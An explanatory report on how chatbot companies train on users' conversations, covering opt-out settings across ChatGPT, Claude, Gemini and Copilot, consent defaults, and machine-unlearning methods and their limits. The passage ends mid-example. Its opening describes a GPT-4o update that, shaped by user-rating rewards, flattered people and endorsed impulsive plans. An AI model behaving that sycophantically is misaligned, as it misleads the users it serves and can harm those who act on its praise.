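OpenAI believes that users' ratings helped make one of its models worse. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Some of its expert testers thought the model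 seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests appeared to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release, and restoring the old version took about 24 hours.

The rollback shows that an operator can quickly undo an update if it has kept the previous checkpoint. But this removes everyone's contribution to the update, so it doesn't help someone who wants only her own removed.

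A written correction gives the operator more information than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks for a yes or no and then has to repeat that she wanted nothing else. The paper's method has the model reassess its original answer in light of her complaint, comparing each word's probability before and after the complaint. If a word's probability falls from 20% to 2%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about −2.3, and the negative value leads training to make that word less likely in future. The complaint therefore provides a separate training signal for every word, without the user having to rate the answer.

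### Remembering one person or changing the model for everyone

Suppose the 30-day user tells her assistant to stop suggesting recipes with nuts. If the assistant saves this as a memory, the system can add it to the model's input the next time she asks about dinner. This changes the suggestions immediately and only for her, without changing the model's weights. If the operator trains on her correction instead, nothing changes until the next checkpoint, when every user's suggestions may shift slightly.

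She can delete the note later. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that with some services she only has to ask the chatbot. She has no such control over how her correction affects the weights.

The learning models in Kongsilp's experiments fall between the two. Each kept its original weights fixed and stored everything it learned in a small set of additional weights. If such a model served only one person, she could remove everything it had learned from her by deleting those weights, but she could not read them as she can read a list of memories.

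Personal notes can still affect training, because they shape the replies that users accept, correct or rate. OpenAI saw cases where memory made flattery in ChatGPT's replies worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), contractors have also reviewed real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had removed the usernames, but the conversations could come with summaries of the user's memory as context. A fact that someone saved for convenience might therefore help a reviewer identify them.

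### How often chatbots train on their users

Cursor's pace is unusual. Jackson and colleagues say that most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to rate answers, and release a new model every few months. OpenAI's 2025 figures fit that description, showing five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At Meta, one round of the training with hearts used 256 specialised chips for a day or two, but Han and colleagues do not say how often the company would repeat it.

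*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of five chatbots in February 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok trained on consumers' conversations by default, and Gemini generally did so while its activity history was on. DeepSeek reserved the right to train on them but did not make its default clear. Before September 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not train on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback.

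It is much harder to find out what happens to a particular conversation. Christakis found that companies use phrases such as "help improve" for several activities, including training a future model on the text, using it in reinforcement learning, building a filter that detects abuse, and studying it to fix the product. The differences matter to someone who later withdraws, because studying a conversation to fix a bug changes no weights, while using it in reinforcement learning may affect every later version of the model.

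Anthropic says it may use the whole conversation, the user's custom styles and preferences, and data from Claude's Chrome extension, but not files from a connected service such as Google Drive unless she copies their contents into the chat. OpenAI says it reduces personal information in its training data before using it. On the same help page, it does not say when it trains, what share of conversations it selects, or how it scores a user who gives up halfway through. Without a schedule, the 30-day user cannot tell whether data from her first month has already been used to train a checkpoint or is still in a dataset, where the operator could simply delete it.

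## What an opt-out setting stops and what it leaves running

How much the 30-day user gains by opting out depends on whether the opt-out covers her past conversations and on how quickly the operator trains on new ones. Most of the big chatbot companies promise only to leave her later conversations out of training, and they may still use those conversations for other purposes.

### What the companies promise

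Personal ChatGPT accounts share conversations for training by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and users can turn this off without losing their chat history. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains which Claude chats the opt-out covers, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage periods. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) addresses both topics for Gemini. Microsoft released a new Copilot app with separate terms in August 2026, so the Copilot column below applies only to the older app.

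| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot (older app) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
| Training on personal accounts | On by default | On unless the user turns it off; new users choose at sign-up | On by default for adults | On by default, except for some groups and countries |
| What the opt-out covers | New conversations | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs | Future chats | Future conversations |
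| Earlier chats | No promise to exclude them | Excluded from future training runs | No promise to exclude them unless the user deletes them | No promise to exclude them |
| Training already under way | Not stated | Her data stays in | Not stated | Not stated |
| Storage | Until she deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after she deletes the chat; up to 5 years in training data if she allows training | 18 months by default; 72 hours for chats after an opt-out; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read | 18 months by default |
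| Main exceptions | Conversations with a rated answer; some security work | Chats that safety systems flag | Feedback and recent chats sent with it; anonymised data | Product improvement, advertising, safety and security |

Grok and Meta AI also collect conversations to improve their replies, as James (2026) notes in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Christakis found that Grok trains on these conversations by default.

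Anthropic makes the broadest promise about past chats. Once a user turns training off, the company stops using her stored chats in new training runs, although they stay in any run that has already started and in finished models. Microsoft (2025) made a similar promise in January 2025, when it told Copilot users that opting out would exclude their "past, present, and future conversations" and that the change would take effect throughout its systems within 30 days. Its later terms mention only future conversations. Microsoft therefore no longer promises to exclude older conversations after an opt-out, though the new wording doesn't prove that it trains on them.

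Rating an answer is the easiest way to trigger an exception to an opt-out by accident. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-down on one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them, and Google may keep what its reviewers read for up to three years. A user who clicks thumbs-down because an answer about her illness was wrong probably thinks she is just complaining, but she may also have made the whole conversation available for training.

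Companies have better reasons for their safety exceptions. Anthropic may train its internal safety models on flagged chats. It can keep those chats for two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for seven. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for people doing sensitive security work, whatever the user's usual training setting, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. The FDA has a similar reason for keeping trial data, because the data may reveal a danger to other people. But safety systems also flag harmless conversations, and the people who had them lose part of their opt-out.

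The other exceptions have less to do with protecting people. Microsoft says that Copilot's training opt-out does not stop it from using conversations for advertising or general product improvement. Gemini's settings do not control Google's use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. With both products, people who opt out of training can still have their chats used for purposes other than answering them.

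Some steps companies take to protect privacy make withdrawal harder. Google disconnects Gemini chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. If a user later deletes her activity, the reviewed copies stay for up to three years because they are no longer linked to her account. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but not if it has already removed the details that identify the user and separated the chat from her account. Biobank donors face the same problem when a biobank anonymizes their samples. Courts can also order companies to keep data longer, though OpenAI said one such order did not change its users' training choices.

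Besides opting out, users can object to a company's use of their data or ask the company to erase it. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that these rights are limited and that applying such requests to its training data is complex.

### Opting out of a fast system and a slow one

Suppose the 30-day user's assistant gets a new version every five hours, like Composer at its fastest. That makes 144 updates in her first 30 days. By the time she opts out, the model has trained on nearly everything she did, with perhaps only the last five hours, about 0.7% of the month, not yet used.

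Her opt-out keeps the following 30 days of behaviour out of the next 144 updates, but those updates still build on her first month. A broader opt-out like Anthropic's would hardly help her, because the operator has little unused data left to exclude.

Now suppose the operator starts a training run on its stored chats every four months, and the next run begins on day 45. If her opt-out covers all future training runs, opting out on day 30 keeps her whole first month of chats out of the model. If the run had begun on day 20, opting out on day 30 would have been too late for the chats already in it.

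If the opt-out covers only new conversations, the operator can still include chats from her first month in the training run on day 45, two weeks after she opted out. To prevent that, she would also have to delete the old chats, and even this might not work in time, because under OpenAI's terms a chat deleted on day 30 could stay on the company's systems until day 60. Anthropic's terms are clearer, because the company promises not to train future models on deleted chats.

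The term "forward-only" doesn't specify whether an opt-out covers future conversations or future training. If it covers only future conversations, the operator can keep using old chats indefinitely. An opt-out from future training also lets users protect old chats that no training run has used yet, which helps much more when training is infrequent. If runs begin every 120 days and people join at random times, about one in four will have a run begin during their first 30 days. The other three-quarters can keep their entire first month out of training by opting out of future runs on day 30.

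A long gap between training runs therefore acts as an accidental cooling-off period. An operator with a fast system could create one deliberately by holding each user's data for three days before training on it, the same period that the American rule on doorstep sales gives buyers to cancel. But Composer could have 14 newer versions by then, making the data less useful for training it. This is presumably why its developers don't wait.

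In 2025, Cursor's users could turn on a Privacy Mode that kept their code out of training. But if a user turns on such a setting after a month, a system that learns this quickly will already have trained on that month's data.

### Finding the switch and keeping it off

Opting out of training can take more than one setting, so a person who has turned one off could easily believe that she has finished. ChatGPT's main training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", but voice mode has a separate control for sharing data, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex has another for the extra context it can collect from a user's coding environment. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn training off in each browser. The older Copilot app also has separate switches for training on written and spoken conversations.

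OpenAI also accepts opt-outs through an online privacy portal. In September 2026, a developer named Edoardo Contente argued that having two routes made it seem as though one might not be enough. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes the dispute. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called the claim "flatly false", and OpenAI's instructions confirm that either route is enough. Contente was wrong about the settings, but if a developer can misread them, other users probably can too.

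That week, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News also reported that they had turned training off and later found it on again, in some cases after an app update or a new subscription. Others, several of them in the EU, said it had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took great care over privacy but did not explain the reports. These reports are weak evidence, because people with a complaint are more likely to post and a forum can't show how many users had the problem. The AI Downside, an unsigned blog, found no evidence that OpenAI was turning training back on deliberately, and suggested that the setting might sometimes reset when the account or app changes.

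Google's "Keep activity" setting for Gemini controls both chat history and training, though its name suggests only chat history. Turning it off also cuts Gemini's access to Google Workspace, including the user's email and documents, so someone who understands the setting may still leave it on because she wants help with her email. According to Google, the menu offers both "Turn off", which leaves old chats in place, and "Turn off and delete activity". Temporary chats let a user avoid training without permanently losing connected apps, but she has to remember to start one each time.

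For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices, so even a careful reader could be left not knowing what would happen to her conversations. Because the study did not test users, it cannot show how many people know that they have a choice.

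### Who can use Meta's objection form

Meta has a form for people who object to its use of their information for Meta AI. Cole (2026) tested it in October for *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, using Meta accounts based in the United States. The option to object did not appear from an American location. Cole then connected through London using a VPN, which can make a connection seem to come from another country. The option appeared, but choosing it led to an error page that read "This form is only available to people in certain regions." Connecting through Belgium had the same result.

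Two Instagram users posted walkthroughs for people in Britain and the EU, and both reported that Meta had approved their objections. The form asked them to explain why they objected. Cole suspected that access might depend on where a person created their account, and asked Meta to clarify.

Cole's single test doesn't establish how Meta decides who can object, and someone who lives in London might have succeeded where someone who only appeared to be there failed. But if Cole's guess is right, an American who moves to London could be unable to use a form that her neighbours can use. The test also shows how a privacy page can mislead people about their options, because Cole could see the choice and click on it but still could not object.

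### Why companies start with training on

Companies mostly defend the default by saying that it improves their products. OpenAI says that training on people's content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives similar reasons and adds that the data will help the company's safety systems catch harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* says that its models can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations, which the company expects to make its products more inclusive.

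These are reasons to train on users' conversations, but not reasons to do so without asking first. The case for not asking also depends on the claim that too few people would agree, or that those who agreed would be unusual. A user gets the improved model whether or not she contributes, so she has little reason to turn sharing on even if she would be happy to share. And if most volunteers were enthusiasts who use the assistant all day, the model might become worse for everyone else.

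Website owners' behaviour suggests that companies are right to expect few volunteers. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals telling AI developers not to train on their content. When a platform or hosting company turned such a signal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, but when site owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. These defaults accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list of sites and 71% on the Slovak list, compared with 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

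Those percentages cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT, because site owners are not chatbot users and different platforms attract different customers. But most owners probably left the setting as they found it, since it is unlikely that owners on one platform overwhelmingly oppose AI training while those on another hardly mind it. So an AI company cannot treat a low opt-out rate as evidence that its users agree to training.

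A low opt-in rate might also do less damage than companies fear. If only 2% of Tab's 400 million daily requests came from people who agreed to share them, Cursor would still have 8 million a day, or about 670,000 in each two-hour cycle. It might be able to correct for some differences between volunteers and other users. A small company would have a harder time, and nobody outside Cursor can say whether 670,000 requests would be enough.

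OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already make many exceptions to their default of training on users' data. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Google leaves audio and video from Gemini's live conversations out of training unless the user allows it. Microsoft excludes under-18s from Copilot training, along with everyone in Brazil, China (except Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. It gives local privacy law as one reason for moving slowly in such countries, which is sensible. But excluding them weakens the argument that companies need data from a variety of users, because a company that mainly wanted to learn local expressions would want to include Brazilians and Nigerians. The exceptions show that the default is a decision about whose data to use, and that businesses get a more protective default than individuals, though they do not prove that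 a company could manage without anyone's data.

Critics object that an opt-out gives the work to the wrong person. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Sony AI, argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that opt-out means "opt-in by default". They are writing about artists, who would have to find every copy of their work online and opt out of every AI system. A chatbot user has an easier job, with one account at each company and a few settings to check. But their other main objection, that opting out no longer works once a developer has trained on something, applies equally to chatbot users.

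The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, accepts that AI tools tend to improve with more data, but insists in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out.

Anthropic has tried something between the two defaults. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the company's move from training only when users turned the setting on to training unless they turn it off. After October 8, 2025, existing users had to select a setting to keep using Claude, and new users choose when they sign up. This is better than a switch that people may never see, especially in a system that trains within hours, because users can refuse before the first update. It works well only if Anthropic makes refusing as easy as agreeing and explains on the screen that users can later stop new training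 but cannot remove their data from a model it has already trained.

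## Removing one person's influence from a trained model

Since about 2015, researchers have looked for ways to remove a person's influence from a model using less computation than retraining it from scratch without their data.

Deleting a person's records doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator cannot simply subtract what that person's data added to them. Suppose a toy model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number a user supplies. Ana supplies 10, so the weight moves to 5. Ben then supplies 4, so it moves to 4.5. If Ana leaves and the operator subtracts the 5 that her number added, the weight becomes −0.5, but a model trained only on Ben's number would have a weight of 2. Ben's number lowered the weight only because Ana's had already raised it above 4.

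*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence on earlier updates as one reason why removal is hard. Another reason is that training programs shuffle their data at random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and nobody can identify the one model the operator would have had without that person's data.

### What counts as removal

Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare two procedures instead of two models. An operator could train a model with a person's data and then unlearn that data, or train without it from the start. Repeating each procedure many times would produce two collections of models. Unlearning is exact when each possible model has the same probability under both procedures.

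Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference between the two. For any set of models T, they require:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The same has to hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped.

- T could be, for example, all the models that reveal a particular user's health condition.
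- ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose 10% of retrained models would reveal the condition, perhaps by chance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, at most 11.05% of unlearned models may reveal it. If ε is 5, the permitted ratio between the two rates is 148, which is too loose to be a useful limit in this example. When ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact.

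Even if the unlearned weights are close to the retrained ones, someone may still be able to tell from them that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model in which one weight stays at exactly zero unless the model was trained on a certain record. An operator could shrink that weight until it hardly affected any prediction, but anyone who saw that it wasn't zero would know the record had been used.

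### Retraining part of the model

Full retraining meets the exact standard, and an operator could save money by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) mentions this possibility but says that retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method called SISA that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The operator divides the training data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, and they make predictions by voting. When someone asks to have their data deleted, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held it.

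With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on about 5% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. If 20 deletions fall at random, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is (19/20)^20, or about 36%, so the operator can expect to retrain about 13 of the 20 shards. With 60 deletions, the operator can expect to retrain about 95% of the shards, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

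That calculation assumes one record per deletion. The 30-day user may have left hundreds of records, and if the operator had assigned just 100 of them to shards at random, her request alone would affect nearly every shard. An operator that wants to remove people with little computation has to keep each person's data together from the start.

The operator can save more time by adding each shard's data in slices, with a checkpoint before each slice. It then restarts from the last checkpoint before her data was added. For a single request, this saves on average at most a third of the remaining work.

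How well SISA works depends on the task. On a dataset of shopping records, 20 shards with 50 slices each made retraining 4.63 times as fast for eight deletion requests, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each small model was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. In a test on another set of images, starting from a model already trained on ImageNet kept the accuracy loss below one point, but SISA cannot remove anything from that starting model.

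Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator has to plan for such a method before training, so it can't help with an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. A chatbot built this way would also have to run all 20 models for each answer. SISA seems better suited to a small model that filters suggestions than to the main model behind an assistant.

### Calculating the correction

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating how the weights should change. Their method is for simple models whose training error, drawn as a graph, forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Training finds the bottom of the bowl. Removing a record changes the bowl's shape slightly, and the method estimates where the new bottom is:

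new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the slope that the removed record contributed at the old bottom, and H describes how sharply the new bowl curves. Mathematicians call this a Newton step.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to the average of ten users' numbers. The average is 6, and a user who supplied 15 leaves. If each user's error is half the squared difference between the weight and their number, Δ is 6 − 15 = −9, and H is 9 because each of the nine remaining users adds 1. The new weight is 6 − 9/9 = 5, which is exactly the average of the remaining users' numbers.

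For most models the bowl isn't perfectly regular, so the step lands slightly off. The remaining error is small when the dataset is large, but it could still reveal something about the record. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding random noise during training, which lets them prove a guarantee with specific values of ε and δ. The error can build up over repeated deletion requests. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that when a model has roughly as many weights as training records, even one deletion needs at least two Newton steps to keep the model's predictions accurate.

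This proof does not apply to neural networks, because their error graphs have many valleys instead of a single bowl. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested a method of this type on a neural network anyway. They repeatedly trained a small image model on different selections of data, applied the unlearning method, and tried to guess from the result which images the model had seen and supposedly forgotten. If unlearning had worked, they could have done little better than chance. They used their success rate to calculate a minimum value for the true ε.

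For the Newton-style method, ε was at least 142.5. That permits a probability ratio with 62 digits, so the guarantee was worthless. The method came with a proof, but the proof assumed a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function.

Two newer methods with proofs designed for neural networks did much better. One, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains onward without the deleted data and adds noise at the end. The audit found very small minimum values of ε for both methods. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a low minimum only means that the audit failed to detect a problem. For the other method, the minimum stayed near zero even when the researchers loosened the guarantee to ε = 100,000, a level that offers no protection. The proof for rewind-to-delete also covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is not how large language models are trained.

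### Training a language model to forget a text

Few of these guarantees apply to large language models, so developers mostly change the model's behaviour and then test whether they can still recover the material from it.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the text that the model should forget, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text. If the model gives "diabetes" a 60% chance after "Ana's illness is", each step pushes the figure down. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness. Simultaneously training the model on text worth keeping reduced the loss of usefulness to 18%. A related method, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity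 when it processes text about an unwanted topic.

These methods push the finished model away from certain outputs, but they don't work out what the model would have been without the person's data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when a model is trained in stages, as current chatbots are, the result of any method that uses only the material to be forgotten depends on the order of training. No such method can therefore match retraining without that material in every case.

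A company can also leave the model alone and filter its answers, but this removes nothing from the model. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods of this kind preserve a model's general abilities but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. A filter can even require the company to keep what the person wanted deleted. For example, to block answers that mention the 30-day user's health condition, the company may need a record of her name and the condition. And if a company publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

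Still, a filter may be enough if she is only worried that the assistant will reveal her information to others. CNIL accepts filters in some cases where retraining would be disproportionate.

### Forgotten material that comes back

In 2024, two groups of researchers found that language models often hid information instead of losing it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small Meta model. They made it unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't tell anyone when another did, so a model that had lost the remaining facts should have had to guess. Instead, its accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same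 retraining. This held for every method they tried on facts from the model's main training, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining. They used quantization, a common form of compression that rounds a model's weights to save memory. Their models had kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

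Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, Zhang and colleagues' formula rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are only 0.00625, so the two values remain different after rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7b, where 8-bit versions stayed close to the uncompressed models and 4-bit versions did much worse.

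Neither test requires an elaborate attack. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, and a continually learning system routinely gets further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless data could bring back forgotten material, even when the data did not contain it. An operator might therefore remove information about a user's health condition from a model, then accidentally restore it in a later update.

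Later work suggests that the compression problem can be solved. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted recovery at 8 and 4 bits across several models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results for removing the Harry Potter novels, with every model compressed to 4 bits. On repeating passages word for word, the original model scored 94.02, a model retrained without the novels 14.00, and the unlearned model 0.87. On questions about the novels' content, the unlearned model scored 25.48 and the retrained model 24.41.

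The scores on content are close to what real removal would produce. The score of 0.87 is further from the definition of unlearning, although it looks even better. A model that had never been trained on the novels would still get some of the wording right, so one that gets almost none right may be suppressing text it can still identify. An outsider might be able to use this to work out what the company had removed.

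Further training is still the harder test for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the version that had been through RMU and by 30 in the one that had been through an improved RMU. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test with invented authors, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. One pass of retraining on the forgotten material still noticeably weakened the unlearning from both methods. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining used the same facts that the test asked about, and a model that had never known them would also have learned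 some of them.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a method that slowed the return of forgotten facts in Llama 2 more than gradient ascent did, but less than real retraining did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that forgotten knowledge returns because most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which later training easily restores, and leave the weaker ones alone. Its method targets the weaker patterns, and much less of the knowledge came back.

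The most convincing improvement is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model that had seen the unwanted information to imitate one that had not. A few steps of further training undid the unlearning, which showed that the model could behave correctly and still retain the unwanted abilities. But when a new model with random weights learned to imitate an unlearned model, it picked up the wanted behaviour without those abilities. A variant that needs less compute starts from a copy of the old weights with noise added. Many companies already train smaller models to imitate larger ones, so some could add an unlearning step first. They would still have to pay for a new round of training, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

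Most of these experiments concern books, dangerous knowledge or invented people, not a user's chats. Chats may be easier to remove, because companies often add them in later rounds of training. Deeb and Roger found signs that facts learned in a short extra round of training were harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the main training. That comparison used made-up birthdays, so it is only weak evidence about chats.

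### Why success is hard to prove

Suppose the operator tells the 30-day user that it has removed her influence. She cannot check this from the model's weights, even if the operator lets her see them.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). A training program usually adjusts each weight by the average of the changes that the records in a small batch would make. Say her record would raise a weight by 4 and another person's by 2, for an average of 3. Two other records that would raise it by 1 and 5 also average 3. Without changing the model, a dishonest operator could replace the first pair with the second in its training log and claim that it had never used her data. Thudi and colleagues showed that such forgery is possible with standard models and datasets, with only tiny numerical errors like those that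 occur when someone repeats a calculation on different hardware.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a test of the finished weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that an operator left someone's data out of training. An outside auditor has to examine the removal procedure and confirm that the operator followed it.

A model may still need changing even if the same weights could have arisen without the user's data, because they may have been less likely to arise that way. A model trained without her chats could state her health condition by luck, while a model trained on them might do so reliably. The formula with ε and δ compares these probabilities, but an operator cannot tell from a single finished model how probable it was. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) makes a related point, that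 definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit because nobody has the retrained model to compare with. It proposes testing instead whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit can detect a bad method, but it requires running training and unlearning dozens of times. Only the operator, or an auditor with its cooperation, could do that for a commercial model. A user could try a simpler check, such as planting an odd phrase in her chats and later testing whether the model completes it. However, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest company can evade such checks.

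Someone who has copies of a model from before and after a deletion can sometimes work out what the operator deleted by comparing them. If a company publishes its models' weights, a request to be forgotten might therefore draw attention to the person who made it.

### Whether partial removal is worth having

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect too much of unlearning because they confuse removing data with controlling what a model says. Keeping information out of a model's answers does not remove it from the weights, and a model may still produce information similar to a record deleted from its training data. They give the example of an image model trained only on images with permissive licences. It could still draw Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of him, some perhaps from Disney World.

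A company also has to decide which data counts as a user's. The 30-day user's own chats are easy to find, but her sister may have mentioned the same illness in another account. An operator asked to remove photographs of a user has to decide whether to include family pictures or ones where she is only in the background. Removing more data protects her better, but it also removes other people's contributions and can change the model's answers on apparently unrelated subjects.

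These are good reasons not to treat unlearning as a guarantee, but weaker reasons not to use it. Guo and colleagues call their standard very strong and accept that less demanding ones may give people what they want. Bogen and colleagues expect limited benefits from unlearning, and suggest that courts and regulators could ask whether a company made a reasonable effort instead of demanding perfect results.

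The value of partial removal depends on who might look for the information. A curious colleague who types the user's name into a chatbot cannot retrain the model or compress its weights. If unlearning cuts the chance that the chatbot reveals her illness to that colleague from 60% to 1%, it helps her a lot, even though an expert with the weights could recover the information. The company does have the weights, so it should repeat its tests after each compression or update. It should also tell her that it has made the information harder to get at, not that it has deleted it.

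Partial removal does much less for someone who objects to contributing at all, like a biobank donor who opposes the research itself. Lowering the chance of an embarrassing answer doesn't address that objection.

### Removing behaviour that left no text behind

The 30-day user's month of rejected suggestions is harder to deal with than her illness. An operator can ask the model about the illness before and after unlearning, but can't find out by asking whether she rejected a particular suggestion, because her rejection only made similar suggestions slightly less likely.

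Researchers have adapted unlearning to this kind of data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) presents a method that removes selected feedback from a system with the same two parts as Meta's heart reward. The method reverses the feedback's effect on the predictor, then uses the corrected predictor to train the language model further. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a counterpart of gradient ascent for a robot that learns from its users' corrections. The robot is trained to fit one user's corrections less well while still fitting everyone else's.

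Such reversals can overshoot. If a user's rejection made a suggestion less likely, training in the opposite direction makes it more likely, and nothing in the method stops the training at the point where the model would have been without her. *Obliviate* (2026), a method for recommender systems, handled deletions of up to 20% of the data and ran up to three times as fast as strong methods based on retraining. One of its steps pushes the deleted interactions towards negative preferences. A person who withdraws her record of watching a film may therefore be treated as someone who didn't like it. That may work well as engineering, but she only asked the company to stop using her opinion.

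The obvious test is to compare the result with a model retrained without her data. For one user, this would probably be inconclusive, because in a training cycle as large as Tab's, her effect is likely to be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data. Neither she nor the operator can show whether any of her influence remains. An expensive retraining run for her rejections alone is therefore hard to justify, but a promise to remove them is also worth little unless someone can inspect the procedure.

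A group's withdrawal can change a model measurably, even when one person's does not. In the earlier example of Tab's reward, the rewards from people who rejected most suggestions and people who accepted most of them averaged out to zero. If half of the rejecters left and the operator retrained without them, the average would rise to about +0.08 and the model would make such suggestions more often. An auditor could measure that change, and so could the remaining rejecters, who would get more of the suggestions they usually turn down.

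## Why removal is harder when the model keeps changing

Unlearning research usually starts from a fixed set of training data. A continually learning system has no such set, because each version of the model helps to produce the data for the next one:

next model = update(current model, what users did while using the current model)

The 30-day user's rejections changed the weights directly. The new weights then changed the suggestions other people saw, and the operator trained on those people's responses too. Removing her records does not remove the other people's responses.

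### Two meanings of "without her"

In the earlier toy model, a single weight moves halfway towards each number a user supplies. Ana's 10 moved it from 0 to 5, and Ben's 4 then moved it to 4.5. Suppose Ben sees the current weight before he answers. He prefers 3, but the number he sees sways him, so he gives the midpoint between the two. He saw 5 and answered 4. If Ana had never used the system, he would have seen 0 and answered 1.5.

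The weight then has three possible values:

- 4.5 with both people's answers
- 2 if the operator deletes Ana's answer and keeps Ben's 4
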